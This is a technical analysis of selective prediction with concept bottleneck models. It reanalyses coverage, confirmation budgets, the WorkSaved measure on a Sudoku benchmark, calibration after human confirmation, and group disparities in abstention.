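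| | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.15 | τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected with a fixed band | 21.0% | 32.2% | 43.4% |
| Expected with an accuracy target | 32.2% | 43.4% | 80.3% |
| Reported | 32.3% | 43.6% | 80.4% |

The coin toss is itself an inference; the published formula flips values instead. If it flipped 25% of them, no calibrated confidence could exceed 84.7%, and coverage at τ = 0.1 would be zero on either reading.

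A coverage of 0% therefore means that the model was not right on 95% of its answers at any threshold, though it may have answered many cases. The results are also somewhat optimistic, because the accuracy behind each figure comes from the test labels, whereas a clinic has to choose its threshold before it knows the right answers.

The budget percentage is ambiguous too. In 2024 the researchers wrote that the budget controls "the number of examples to confirm", which suggests a share of the cases. In a footnote to the 2023 version, the budget can be either a share of the cases or an average number of concepts per case, and the footnote doesn't specify which one the experiments used.

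For the greedy policy on flycatchers, the 10% budget cannot be a share of the cases. Without confirmation, the model with propagation could not cover all 52 photographs at 80% accuracy, so it must have been wrong on at least 11. With the 10% budget, it covered all 52 at 95% accuracy, so it was wrong on at most 2. Confirmation therefore corrected the model on at least 9 photographs, but confirming 10% of the cases would have reached only 5.

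The percentage is more likely a share of the concept values. If so, a 10% budget allows an average of 11 answers per bird or 1.7 per lesion, and a 50% budget allows 56 per bird or 8.5 per lesion. It is unclear whether the random policy used the same unit, since the 2024 paper describes it once as picking concepts and once as picking instances. If the units differed, the two policies received different amounts of help.

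### The effect of propagation

Without any confirmation, propagation had very different effects on the two bird tasks.

| Dataset | τ | End-to-end | Baseline | With propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| warbler | 0.05 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 74.0% |
| warbler | 0.1 | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% |
| flycatcher | 0.05 | 0% | 26.9% | 0% |
| flycatcher | 0.1 | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% |
| melanoma | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 4.3% |
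| melanoma | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 14.3% |
| skincancer | 0.05 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| skincancer | 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 36.6% |

Propagation raised coverage on warblers at τ = 0.05 by almost 57 percentage points, but on flycatchers it lowered coverage from 26.9% to zero. Both changes look smaller when expressed as numbers of photographs.

At τ = 0.1, the model with propagation covered 19 flycatchers, so it could make at most one mistake and still reach 90% accuracy. Those 19 answers missed the 95% target, so it must have made exactly one mistake, for an accuracy of 94.7%. One more correct label would have raised its coverage at τ = 0.05 from zero to at least 36.5%, above the baseline.

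The gain on warblers could be just as fragile. The baseline covered 111 photographs at 90% accuracy but not at 95%, so it made between 6 and 11 mistakes on them. The model with propagation covered the same number at 95%, so it made at most 5. The difference between the two models could be anywhere from 1 to 11 mistakes.

The results on skin lesions favour propagation more consistently. At τ = 0.1, propagation raised coverage from zero to 14.3% (10 lesions) for melanoma and from zero to 36.6% (30 lesions) for skin cancer.

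### Adding confirmation

The clearest separation of the effects is on flycatchers, at τ = 0.05 and with a 20% budget.

| Method | Coverage | Photographs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no confirmation | 26.9% | 14 |
| Baseline, random confirmation | 46.2% | 24 |
| Propagation, random confirmation | 63.5% | 33 |
| Propagation, greedy confirmation | 84.6% | 44 |

Each of the three steps adds between 9 and 11 photographs, but their effects aren't independent. Propagation adds 9 photographs when combined with random confirmation and loses 14 when used alone. The experiment also has no baseline for greedy confirmation without propagation, so it can't show whether the greedy rule would work as well that way.

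The last two rows show the effect of the greedy rule itself. The 2024 tables omit the combination of propagation and random confirmation, although the text gives its 63.5% for flycatchers. The 2023 version has the full results and adds two larger bird tasks, recognising birds from the 10 most common groups and from the 60 least common. The percentages for these two tasks are consistent with test sets of 1,198 photographs each. The figures below are all from Joren and colleagues' 2023 version, with propagation and τ = 0.05.

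| Dataset | 10%: random | greedy | 20%: random | greedy | 50%: random | greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| warbler | 92.0% | 85.3% | 94.7% | 90.0% | 83.3% | 86.7% |
| flycatcher | 51.9% | 100% | 63.5% | 84.6% | 82.7% | 100% |
| melanoma | 11.4% | 2.9% | 37.1% | 61.4% | 44.3% | 72.9% |
| skincancer | 9.8% | 25.6% | 17.1% | 32.9% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Common birds | 10.2% | 21.7% | 11.7% | 35.2% | 17.0% | 100% |
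| Rare birds | 2.8% | 32.7% | 8.5% | 33.6% | 14.5% | 100% |

On the four small test sets, the greedy rule beat random choice in eight comparisons and lost in four. On the two larger sets, it won every comparison, at all four values of τ and all three budgets. These larger-set comparisons, which the 2024 paper does not include, are the best evidence for the rule on images, because a few photographs could not have produced such large gaps.

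The rule also covered fewer cases than random choice on some of the synthetic data, where chance is not a plausible explanation. On noisyconcepts25 at τ = 0.1 with a 50% budget, it covered 38.7% of cases, compared with 42.0% for random choice. On noisyconcepts75 with a 10% budget, it covered none, compared with 3.2% for random choice.

### Results that favour the method less

In the 2024 paper, greedy confirmation left skin cancer coverage at zero under every budget at τ = 0.05. At τ = 0.1, a 20% budget raised coverage only from 36.6% to 39.0%, a gain of two lesions. At τ = 0.15, the same budget raised it from 36.6% to 85.4%.

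The 2023 figures for the same task at τ = 0.05 are 25.6%, 32.9% and zero for the three budgets. The melanoma results also changed, with greedy confirmation at a 10% budget covering 2.9% of lesions in 2023 and 38.6% in 2024. The bird and synthetic results that appear in both versions are the same, so the researchers apparently reran only the skin tasks. The method and dataset sizes did not change, which suggests that the skin lesion results depend heavily on details of the run.

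The end-to-end network was often the better model without human confirmation. At τ = 0.1, it covered 82.7% of flycatchers, compared with 36.5% for the model with propagation. On warblers at τ = 0.05, it covered 129 photographs. Greedy confirmation covered 128, 135 and 130 with the three budgets, so it gained at most six photographs over the end-to-end network, which needed no concepts.

Those six photographs would have required many human answers about concepts, though a person could have identified the six birds directly. Propagation alone left 39 warbler photographs unanswered at τ = 0.05. The 20% budget allows about 870 answers if it refers to the concept values of these 39 photographs, or 3,360 if it refers to the whole test set.

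Concepts had a clear advantage for melanoma. The end-to-end network could not reach 80% accuracy at any coverage, while greedy confirmation with a 20% budget covered 52.9% of lesions at 95% accuracy. The gap may be due as much to the network having few lesions to learn from as to the value of concepts.

More confirmation did not always increase coverage. With the greedy rule, coverage of warblers at τ = 0.1 fell from 100% with a 20% budget to 92.7% with a 50% budget. The accuracy target offers a simpler explanation for this drop than the fact that an extra answer can move a case back into a fixed abstention band. To cover all 150 photographs at 90% accuracy, the model can make at most 15 mistakes, so a sixteenth would force it to leave some unanswered.

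### Designing a fair comparison

#### Give each method the same human effort

A fair test would give every method the same number of minutes of human effort. For the end-to-end network, people should spend that time fully reviewing the cases it leaves unanswered. Otherwise, the test would compare a model that has human help with one that doesn't.

Suppose a full diagnosis takes two minutes and a concept check takes 20 seconds. In an hour, a clinician could diagnose 30 lesions referred by the end-to-end network or check 180 concepts for the bottleneck model. The better system is the one that leaves fewer lesions undecided after that hour, provided its own labels meet the accuracy target.

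Testing all four combinations of propagation and selection rule would also fill the gap in the flycatcher experiment. Random selection needs many repetitions, because a single draw may pick unusually useful or useless concepts.

#### Choose the threshold before testing

The researchers should choose τ on validation data and apply it unchanged to the test set. They should report the test accuracy even if it misses the target, along with the number of labels and mistakes, because reporting "18 of 19 correct" is more informative than reporting a coverage of zero.

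The full accuracy–coverage curve would show whether a result depends on one threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) says that studies of selective prediction usually report such curves without checking calibration, while studies of calibration usually omit the curves. A fair comparison should report both the curve and the calibration.

Averages can also hide differences between groups of patients. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention may widen gaps in coverage or accuracy, and that the cause may be hard to trace when the concepts, their labels and the model can all contribute. Reporting results for each group would at least show the gaps.

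#### Report intervals for the difference

Even with a threshold fixed in advance, covering 44 of 52 flycatchers gives a 95% interval for coverage of about 73% to 92%. For the 33 covered with random confirmation, the interval is about 50% to 75%. Both policies ran on the same photographs, so an interval for the difference in coverage would be more useful than two separate ones.

A paired bootstrap gives an interval for the difference in coverage between the two methods. It repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size from the original, with replacement, and records the difference on each draw. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If a patient has several photographs, the procedure should draw patients instead of photographs. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) uses such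 intervals to compare uncertainty scores, with 1,000 images in each test fold.

A rough calculation shows how large a test set should be. Suppose the greedy rule answers 15% of cases that random choice leaves unanswered, and random choice answers 5% that the greedy rule leaves unanswered, so the true gain in coverage is 10 percentage points. With 52 cases, the confidence interval extends about 12 points either way, so the test could easily miss the gain. With about 290 cases, it would extend 5 points either way.

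#### Repeat the split and the training

Bootstrapping one test set does not measure how much the results vary between training runs. To measure that, the researchers need to split the data several times, train new detectors and front-end models on each split, and rerun every method. The changes in the skin results between 2023 and 2024 suggest that this variation could be as large as the effects under study.

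### Later tests

No independent group appears to have repeated the 2024 image experiments. The closest follow-up is by Skirzyński and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original and uses Sudoku boards instead. They turned four kinds of bottleneck model into selective classifiers, calibrated them on validation data, and used ten random seeds and paired significance tests. They also question the use of CUB, the dataset behind the 2024 bird tasks, because it has noisy, missing and subjective concept labels, and they see no clear practical reason for anyone to correct them.

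*Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shen et al., 2025) independently tests how to select concepts for correction. On two text datasets, AGNews and CEBaB, using a linear model to select them led to worse predictions than selecting at random, while the paper's tree-based method did better. The linear rule is not the greedy rule, and the models labeled every case. But the 2024 experiments also used a linear score, from logistic regression, to judge which concepts matter, so the greedy rule's advantage on birds may not carry over to tasks where the label depends on combinations of concepts.

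## Setting the size of the confirmation budget

A larger confirmation budget usually lets the model label more cases, but it also takes more of people's time. Skirzyński and colleagues combine the two in a measure called WorkSaved, which is coverage minus the average share of concepts that people had to confirm:

WorkSaved = Pr(ŷ ≠ ⊥) − E[|S| / m].

Here |S| is the number of concepts confirmed on a case, m is the number of concepts, and E is the average over all cases, including those that the model labels without help.

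Suppose a model abstains on 200 of 1,000 Sudoku boards, and a person confirms 3 of the 27 concepts on each. That is 600 checks out of a possible 27,000, which lowers WorkSaved by 2.2 percentage points. If the answers let the model label 50 more boards, coverage rises from 80% to 85% and WorkSaved is 82.8%. Because 600 checks are about as much work as fully reviewing 22 boards, WorkSaved improves only if the answers let the model label at least 23 of the 200.

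### What WorkSaved counts and what it leaves out

The formula assumes that a full review takes as much work as m checks. This is reasonable for Sudoku, where reviewing a board means checking its 27 rules, but less so for melanoma. If a diagnosis takes two minutes and a concept check takes 20 seconds, a check takes a sixth as long as a diagnosis, but with 17 concepts WorkSaved subtracts only a seventeenth. Developers can correct this by replacing 1/m with the measured ratio of check time to diagnosis time.

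Confirming concepts lowers the method's score if the case stays unresolved. If a person confirms all 27 concepts on a board and the model still abstains, that board contributes −1 to the average, whereas a board that goes straight to full review contributes 0. The measure thus assumes that the reviewer starts again without using the earlier answers.

WorkSaved leaves out the time it takes to switch between cases. Suppose opening a board takes 60 seconds and checking a rule takes 10, so a full review takes 330 seconds. In the example above, fully reviewing all 200 abstained boards would take 18.3 hours. If one person checks three rules on each board and someone else then fully reviews the 150 that remain unresolved, the total is 18.8 hours. Confirmation then adds time, even though WorkSaved rose from 80% to 82.8%. If the first person instead goes on to check the other 24 rules on each unresolved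 board, the total is 15 hours.

With its default of equal costs, WorkSaved also does not account for expertise, so an assistant's check of pigmentation counts the same as a specialist's check of vessels. Nor does it account for errors, since a wrong label adds as much to coverage as a right one. It is therefore a fair comparison only between models or budgets that meet the same accuracy target.

### The Sudoku benchmark

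Skirzyński and colleagues measured WorkSaved on validating completed Sudoku boards, using the 27 rules as concepts. Each rule requires a row, column or block to contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The researchers chose this task because the work a person saves is easy to count. They expect the results to carry over to document checking, where a form is likewise valid only if it meets many conditions.

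The dataset has 1,000 boards, half of them valid, split into 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing. Each invalid board is a valid one with between one and nine changes, such as two digits swapped in a column. The board images contain some printed digits, handwriting that differs from board to board, and small pencil marks in some cells. The images come in two resolutions, called sharp and blurred below. The handwriting is legible in the sharp images, which have 50 pixels per cell, but hard to read in the blurred ones, which have 10.

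A digit reader converted each image into 81 digits, which the models used as input. The researchers used the validation boards to fit Platt scaling to each model's label probabilities and to set the abstention threshold for 99% accuracy. They kept that threshold for every budget and repeated everything with ten random seeds. A sequential rule chose the questions one at a time, and the person always answered correctly.

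Without confirmation, the standard concept bottleneck model covered 79.8% of the sharp boards, while a black-box network that predicted validity directly covered 2.6%. Skirzyński and colleagues suggest that the concept model's task is easier because it learns the individual rules separately from how they combine. The concept model also benefits from a design that already groups the cells into rows, columns and blocks, whereas the black-box network has to learn these groups from 600 boards.

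### Diminishing returns

The table shows how the standard model's results changed with the limit on checks per abstained board.

| Limit | Sharp: coverage | Sharp: WorkSaved | Blurred: coverage | Blurred: WorkSaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 79.8% | 58.8% | 58.8% |
| 1 | 81.8% | 81.0% | 64.7% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 84.0% | 81.9% | 70.6% | 66.6% |
| All 27 | 88.5% | 74.5% | 88.5% | 66.6% |

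On 1,000 sharp boards, a limit of three takes about 570 checks and produces 42 additional labels, or roughly 14 checks per label. Raising the limit from three to 27 adds 45 more labels but takes about 3,200 more checks, or 71 per label. A person could review those 45 boards in full with 1,215 checks.

Most of the extra checks go to boards that the model never labels. With no limit on checks, the model still abstains on 11.5% of the sharp boards after a person checks all 27 rules on each. These boards account for 11.5 of the 14 points of checking effort. The boards that the model labels after confirmation need only about eight checks each.

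The fall to 74.5% therefore depends on how WorkSaved treats unresolved boards. Someone who has checked all 27 rules knows whether the board is valid and doesn't need to review it further. If those checks counted as the review, WorkSaved would be 86.0% with all checks and about 83.7% with up to three, so the larger budget would be better. The original calculation is more appropriate for a task like melanoma, where a clinician who has confirmed every concept may still have to make a diagnosis.

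#### The best budgets

Skirzyński and colleagues tried limits of 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and 27 checks. Average WorkSaved was highest at three checks on sharp boards and eight on blurred ones. Blurred boards benefit from more checks because the detectors make more mistakes on them. These peaks are approximate because the limits in between weren't tested, so the best limit for blurred boards could be anywhere from 6 to 12.

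The decline at large budgets also depends on the strict accuracy target. At a 95% target, the standard model's WorkSaved on sharp boards was 94.8% without checks, 97.3% with up to three checks and 97.6% with all of them. At a 90% target, it was already 99.4% without checks, so checks could add almost nothing. A looser target narrows the abstention band, so fewer boards remain inside it after confirmation.

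#### Spread over seeds

The results varied widely between runs. The 79.8% has a standard error of 5.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 points across the ten runs. For WorkSaved with all checks, the standard error is 11.9 points and the standard deviation is about 38. For the standard model, the gain from 79.8% to 81.9% with up to three checks was not statistically significant, even in a paired test that compared budgets within each run.

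One likely cause is the small validation set. To reach 99% accuracy, a model that labels between 100 and 199 of the 200 validation boards can make only one mistake, and a model that labels fewer than 100 can make none, so a single misjudged board can move the threshold far. In some runs of two other designs, the concept embedding and energy-based models, no threshold reached the target, and the researchers counted coverage as zero.

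#### Unequal costs

The researchers repeated the experiment assuming that a block takes twice as much work to check as a row or column, and again assuming 1.34 units of work for a row, 1.26 for a column and 0.92 for a block. With up to three checks, the standard model's WorkSaved on sharp boards was 81.2% and 81.6% respectively, close to the 81.9% when all three take equal work. With all checks, it fell to 69.9% and 71.9%, compared with 74.5% for equal work.

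Much of this larger drop comes from how the costs are scaled. When blocks cost double, checking a whole board costs 36 units, but the published figures match a calculation that still divides by 27, which counts a complete check as 1.33 reviews. Dividing by 36 instead gives about 74.5%, the same as under equal costs. Developers who set their own costs should divide by the cost of a full review in the same units.

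### Boards that no confirmation can resolve

To find the limit of what confirmation could achieve, Skirzyński and colleagues set every concept to its true value and measured the share of abstained boards that stayed inside the band. The last column of the table gives this share for sharp boards, averaged over runs. The other columns give WorkSaved.

| Model | No checks | Up to three | All | Still unresolved |
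|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.8% | 81.9% | 74.5% | 42% |
| Concept embedding | 72.5% | 80.5% | 86.1% | 12% |
| Probabilistic | 79.5% | 80.3% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Energy-based | 53.1% | 67.1% | 58.0% | 38% |

For three of the four designs, between 38% and 49% of the abstained boards could not be resolved with any number of correct answers, because the front-end model had not learned the validity rule well enough. Boards with two or more broken rules should get a zero probability of being valid, but the standard model's front-end gave an average of 89% to boards with two broken rules, 77% to boards with three, and 54% to boards with four.

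The front-end model here is logistic regression. Converting the three averages to logits shows that each broken rule lowers the score by only about 1. At that rate, an abstention band from 0.1 to 0.9 would contain boards with two to six broken rules, even when the model has exact information about which rules are broken.

Logistic regression can represent the validity rule much better than this. Every invalid board in the benchmark breaks at least two rules. With a weight of 5 for each rule that holds and a constant of −130, a valid board scores 5 × 27 − 130 = 5, a probability of 99.3%. A board with two broken rules scores −5, a probability of 0.7%. The researchers trained the model on only 600 boards with a penalty on large weights, which probably explains why it did not learn weights like these.

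The concept embedding model was more certain about these boards, assigning those with four broken rules a 14% probability of being valid. It was the only design that saved significantly more work when a person could check every concept on a sharp board. It had no such advantage on blurred boards, where 32% of the boards it abstained on stayed unresolved and its WorkSaved with all checks was 53.4%, compared with 66.6% for the standard model.

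Developers can remove the ceiling by writing the known validity rule into the front-end model, which then gives any board with 27 known concepts a label probability of exactly 0 or 1. Skirzyński and colleagues tested such a model for a different purpose, flipping up to 30% of the training labels and measuring accuracy when the models labelled every board. The flipped labels did not affect the written rule's accuracy, while a learned front-end model lost about five points and the black-box network about twenty. They did not report WorkSaved for the written rule. No such rule exists for melanoma, so developers there need more training data or a more suitable front-end model.

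### How small detector errors add up

The detectors identified 97.5% of the concepts correctly on sharp boards and 92.3% on blurred ones. This five-point drop in accuracy reduced the standard model's coverage without checks by 21 points, from 79.8% to 58.8%.

The label depends on all 27 concepts, and at least one was wrong on 25% of the sharp boards and 59% of the blurred ones. If concept errors were independent, these shares would be 50% and 88%. Errors cluster because one misread digit can affect a row, a column and a block at once.

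The shares follow almost directly from the digit reader's error rate, which was 0.3% on sharp boards and 1.1% on blurred ones. If errors on the 81 digits are independent, the chance of at least one misreading is 1 − 0.997⁸¹, or 22%, for a sharp board and 1 − 0.989⁸¹, or 59%, for a blurred one. Lowering the error rate by less than one percentage point would therefore help the blurred boards more than three checks on each abstained board, which raised WorkSaved by about eight points.

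The errors mainly affect valid boards. An invalid board usually still looks invalid when one concept is wrong, but a single false violation makes a valid board look invalid. This happened on 10% of all sharp boards and 28% of all blurred ones. Half of the boards are valid, so that is about one in five valid sharp boards and more than half of the valid blurred ones. The model had to abstain on these boards or mislabel them.

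### Choosing a budget on validation data

The Sudoku results suggest a procedure that works for any task with known concept values on the validation cases:

1. Measure how long a check and a full review take, including the time to open a case, and decide whether a reviewer can build on earlier answers. Use these times in place of the default 1/m.
2. Fix the model, the threshold and the selection rule. Simulate confirmation with a range of limits, such as 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 checks, and calculate WorkSaved for each. If people make mistakes on some concepts, the simulated answers should contain mistakes at the same rate.
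3. Choose the limit with the highest WorkSaved. If several limits are nearly equal, take the smallest, because the calculation usually leaves out some human effort.
4. Set every concept to its true value and count the abstained cases that remain in the band. If there are many, improve the front-end model before paying for more checks.

For each run, Skirzyński and colleagues picked the budget that performed best on the validation boards and applied it to the test boards. On average, WorkSaved was 0.5 points lower than with the best budget in hindsight on sharp boards and 0.6 points lower on blurred ones. The gain over no checks was about 3 points on sharp boards and between 11 and 12 on blurred ones.

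A budget chosen using 200 validation boards still depends on few cases. If the model abstains on 20% of them, the comparison uses about 40 boards, and each one that the model labels after confirmation adds half a percentage point of coverage. Developers can reduce the noise by averaging over several splits of the data. The Python package *Concept Benchmark*, available on PyPI, generates the Sudoku boards and lets users change the limits and the accuracy target, so they can try the procedure before collecting their own concept labels.

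The cases found in step 4 are also worth examining. The Sudoku cases had an obvious feature in common, a small number of broken rules. If unresolved lesions in a clinic shared a feature that people could recognise early, the clinic could send lesions with that feature straight to a specialist.

### A pooled budget or a limit per case

The Sudoku experiments set a limit b on each board, while Joren and colleagues pool a budget B over a batch. Janisch, Pevný and Lisý (2019), in *Classification with Costly Features as a Sequential Decision-Making Problem*, describe a similar choice for models that pay for each piece of information before they predict. If z(x) is the amount spent on case x, the two constraints are

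- average budget: E[z(x)] ≤ b
- hard budget: z(x) ≤ b for every x.

They illustrate an average budget with a doctor who can order more tests for complicated cases as long as simple cases need few. They illustrate a hard budget with a malware-scanning service that has promised an answer within a fixed time.

For the same value of b, the best policy under an average budget is at least as good as the best policy under a hard budget. Any policy that never spends more than b on a case also spends no more than b on average, so the average budget allows every policy that the hard budget allows, and more. Gadgil, Covert and Lee (2023) state this result in *Estimating Conditional Mutual Information for Dynamic Feature Selection*, and flexible budgets also performed best in their experiments.

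Suppose a model abstains on 100 boards. One check is enough for 50 of them, five checks are enough for another 30, and no number of checks can resolve the last 20. With a limit of two checks per board, a person makes 150 checks and the model labels 50 boards. With an average of two checks per board, the person can make 200 checks in total, using one on each of the 50 easy boards and five on each of the 30 harder ones, and the model labels 80 boards.

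That result assumes that the system can identify which 20 boards to skip. If it can't, up to 540 checks could go to those boards, far more than the whole budget. A limit per case protects against this. Developers can pool the budget and also set a maximum per case, based on the sweep over validation data.

#### A price for each check

Janisch and colleagues enforce an average budget b by training the model to minimise its expected loss plus λ times the cost of the information it acquires. During training, λ rises when the average cost is above b and falls when it is below.

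WorkSaved has the same form, with coverage as the benefit and a deduction of 1/m per check. For Sudoku, where m is 27, a check is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a label by more than 1/27, or 3.7 percentage points. A check can also be worthwhile because it makes a later one useful, so this comparison should include follow-up checks.

If the system asks a question only when the expected benefit exceeds a set threshold, it can decide as each case arrives, without collecting a batch first. Developers can raise the threshold if people are getting more questions than they can answer. The number of questions per hour will still vary, so a service with a deadline for every case also needs a hard limit.

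#### The unit of a pooled budget

A pooled budget needs a clear unit before anyone can judge whether the checks saved work. At 95% accuracy, greedy confirmation with a 20% budget raised Joren and colleagues' warbler coverage from 74% to 90%, but it is unclear what the 20% is a share of. If it is a share of the concepts on abstained photographs only, the checks subtract at most 0.26 × 20%, or 5.2 points, and WorkSaved rises to about 85%. If it is a share of the concepts on all photographs and people used the whole budget, the checks subtract 20 points and WorkSaved falls to 70%, below the 74% saved with no confirmation.

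## Checking that the accuracy target holds after confirmation

Developers often set the threshold τ using label probabilities that the model computes without human help. After people confirm uncertain concepts, the model computes new label probabilities and applies the same threshold to them. The accuracy target then holds only if the new probabilities are also reliable.

### Stopping as soon as a case leaves the band

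The model can ask questions until it is confident and still meet the accuracy target, provided that the label probability is always correct given the image and all the answers so far. The decision to stop depends only on the image and those answers, so knowing that questioning stopped gives no further information about the label. The probabilities at which questioning stops are therefore calibrated, and the proof by Joren and colleagues guarantees a selective accuracy of at least 1−τ, just as it does without questions. In significance testing, by contrast, researchers who keep collecting data until a result is significant get too many false positives.

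Among 1,000 lesions like case A, with τ = 0.1, a person finds concept 3 on 600. This raises the label probability for those 600 to 0.925, and the model labels them melanomas. The label is correct for 555 of them, or 92.5%. The lesions that early stopping selects for their favourable answer really are more likely to be melanomas.

### How a calibrated model can miss its target

A model that is calibrated before confirmation may not be calibrated afterwards. Suppose the model estimates the chance of melanoma in case A as 0.925 if concept 3 is present and 0.510 if it is absent, but the true chances are 0.85 and about 0.62. The average is still 0.759, so a calibration check without confirmation wouldn't detect the error. But the model labels every lesion on which the person finds concept 3, and it is right on only 85% of them, below the 90% target.

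One possible cause is that people answer questions only about difficult images. Suppose the correct figure for all lesions with this evidence is 92.5%, but the average is 95% for the three-quarters of images that are clear and 85% for the quarter that are blurred. If the model abstains mainly on the blurred images, the 85% figure applies to the labels it gives after confirmation. This can happen when the concept list is incomplete. Dependence between concepts can have a similar effect, for example if lesions with concept 3 are less likely to have concept 2.

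The system can meet its overall accuracy target even if its accuracy is below the target on images it labels after confirmation. In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the model labels 600 without help and gets 570 right. If it labels another 250 after confirmation and gets 85% of them right, its overall accuracy is about 92%, which meets a 90% target. With a 95% target, the system would meet the target before confirmation but miss it afterward.

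#### Why stopping favours overconfident outputs

In case A, the two errors cancel on average, but only the overestimate moves the case out of the band where the model gives no label.

Asking more questions gives errors in the model's confidence more chances to push it above the threshold for labeling. Suppose the true chance of melanoma is 0.88 for a group of lesions, and the answers hardly change it. After each answer, the model computes either 0.84 or 0.92, each half the time and independently of the previous result. Its errors average zero, and with τ = 0.1 it should abstain on every lesion, because 0.88 is below the threshold of 0.9. But it labels 50% of them after one question, 75% after up to two and 87.5% after up to three. All these labels have a stated confidence of 92%, but only 88% of them are correct.

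### Replaying the policy on validation cases

The remedy is to test the whole procedure, including the questions, on validation cases with known labels and concept values:

1. Run the model on each case and apply the abstention band.
2. If the model abstains, let the selection rule choose a concept, and supply the recorded value as the person's answer. If people make mistakes on that concept, include mistakes at the same rate.
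3. Update the probability and apply the same stopping rule as in real use.
4. Record the final label or abstention, whether the label is right, and how many questions the case needed.
5. Calculate accuracy separately for labels given with and without confirmation.

The test cases should not include any that developers used to train or calibrate the model. The test also needs enough labels of each kind. Among 200 sharp Sudoku boards, for example, allowing at most three checks added only about eight labels on average, far too few to test a 99% target.

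Fitting the threshold τ takes more work than testing it, because τ also determines which cases get questions and when the questions stop. Developers therefore have to repeat the replay for every τ they consider. Without confirmation, they could sort the cases once by confidence and read off the accuracy at each threshold. After the replays, they can certify a threshold by applying the methods for held-out cases to the final outputs.

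A pooled budget complicates the replay because the questions asked about one lesion depend on the other lesions in the batch. Developers should replay batches of the same size as those in use. They should treat each batch as one unit when calculating the uncertainty, because its cases are not independent. A limit per case avoids this problem.

If only the labels given after confirmation miss the accuracy target, developers can use a stricter band for them. With a band from 0.05 to 0.95, case A would stay unanswered because its probability is 0.925. Developers could also fit a separate Platt curve to the probabilities after confirmation. Either change affects when questioning stops, so developers would need to run another replay on fresh cases.

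#### What the Sudoku study did

Skirzyński and colleagues fitted their Platt curve and chose their threshold on validation boards without any checks, then kept that threshold for every budget. They report coverage and WorkSaved after confirmation, but not selective accuracy. So the 84.0% coverage on sharp boards with up to three checks doesn't show that the additional labels met the 99% target.

The predictions made after confirmation may well have met the accuracy target, since every human answer was correct and replaced a possible detector error. A calibration curve fitted before confirmation can be too cautious afterwards. Before any checks, an output typical of two broken rules may come from a valid board with a misread digit, so it should remain uncertain. Once a person has confirmed both violations, the board is certainly invalid, but the old curve still gives that score the same probability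 as before.

This may explain some of the boards that stayed unresolved after a person had checked all 27 rules. The averages for the standard model imply a logit of about 2.1 for a board with two broken rules and about 4.1 for a valid board. A new Platt curve with a = 5 and b = −15.5 would give the valid board a 99.3% probability of being valid and the board with two broken rules 0.7%. Because this calculation uses averages, the curve wouldn't separate every board so cleanly, but the result suggests that replaying the policy could increase coverage as well as test accuracy.

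### Accuracy and coverage by group

A system can meet its accuracy target overall but miss it badly for some groups of patients. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested ordinary selective classifiers on five image and text datasets. As the models abstained more, average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-performing group sometimes fell.

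One of their tasks was to detect pleural effusion, or fluid around the lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may not have been diagnosed yet.

Abstention can raise or lower a group's accuracy, depending on the group's margins. A margin is the model's confidence, counted as positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins near zero, so if most of a group's margins are negative, the remaining cases can be wrong even more often. Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, more abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

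Suppose the margins in two groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and the model abstains whenever the margin is within one standard deviation of zero. Accuracy on the cases it still answers rises from 80% to 93% in one group but falls from 45% to about 41% in the other.

Selective prediction can raise a group's accuracy while widening the gap between that group and others. On MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, reducing coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst. Jones and colleagues reduced such gaps by training models to minimise the worst group's loss, but this requires group labels during training.

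#### Later evidence

More recent work confirms the concern but shows that the size of the problem depends on the data and the confidence score. *The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) studied three vision-language models, which classify images by comparing them with text and do not use concept bottlenecks.

The target coverage was 80% on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land or water backgrounds. When confidence was the difference between the two highest class scores, coverage for the group answered least often was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage. Using only the highest score reduced this gap to between 4 and 6 points but raised the overall error rate by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On NICO++, which shows objects in six kinds of setting, the same change raised the error rate in the worst setting by 5.4 to 6.6 points and did not consistently narrow the coverage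 gap.

Sahoo and colleagues also point out that adding random noise to a confidence score can equalise coverage across groups while causing more errors. Developers should therefore look at coverage and accuracy together for each group, because a smaller coverage gap is not an improvement in itself.

The usual group comparisons may also be too coarse. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that studies of abstention typically check only broad protected groups, although abstaining on low confidence particularly affects small subgroups. In support of abstention, it cites a 2021 result that a classifier forced to answer every case cannot always satisfy some fairness criteria. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the main risk arises when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups.

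#### What confirmation could change

Joren and colleagues suggest that a suitable confirmation policy could reduce such disparities, but they report no results by group. Confirmation would help if the main problem were poor concept detection in one group, though the outcome also depends on who gets the questions.

Suppose a clinic has 800 lesions from group 1 and 200 from group 2. The model abstains on 120 from group 1 and 100 from group 2. Each of these lesions needs one question in group 1 and three in group 2, and the answers lead to a label 60% of the time in both groups. The table shows two ways to use 150 questions.

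| Questions go to | Coverage in group 1 | Coverage in group 2 | Labels gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 85% | 50% | 0 |
| Group 1 first | 94% | 53% | 78 |
| Group 2 first | 85% | 65% | 30 |

A policy that maximises coverage would start with group 1 and widen the gap from 35 to 41 points. Starting with group 2 would narrow the gap to 20 points but produce fewer than half as many new labels. A clinic could reserve part of the budget for group 2 as a compromise.

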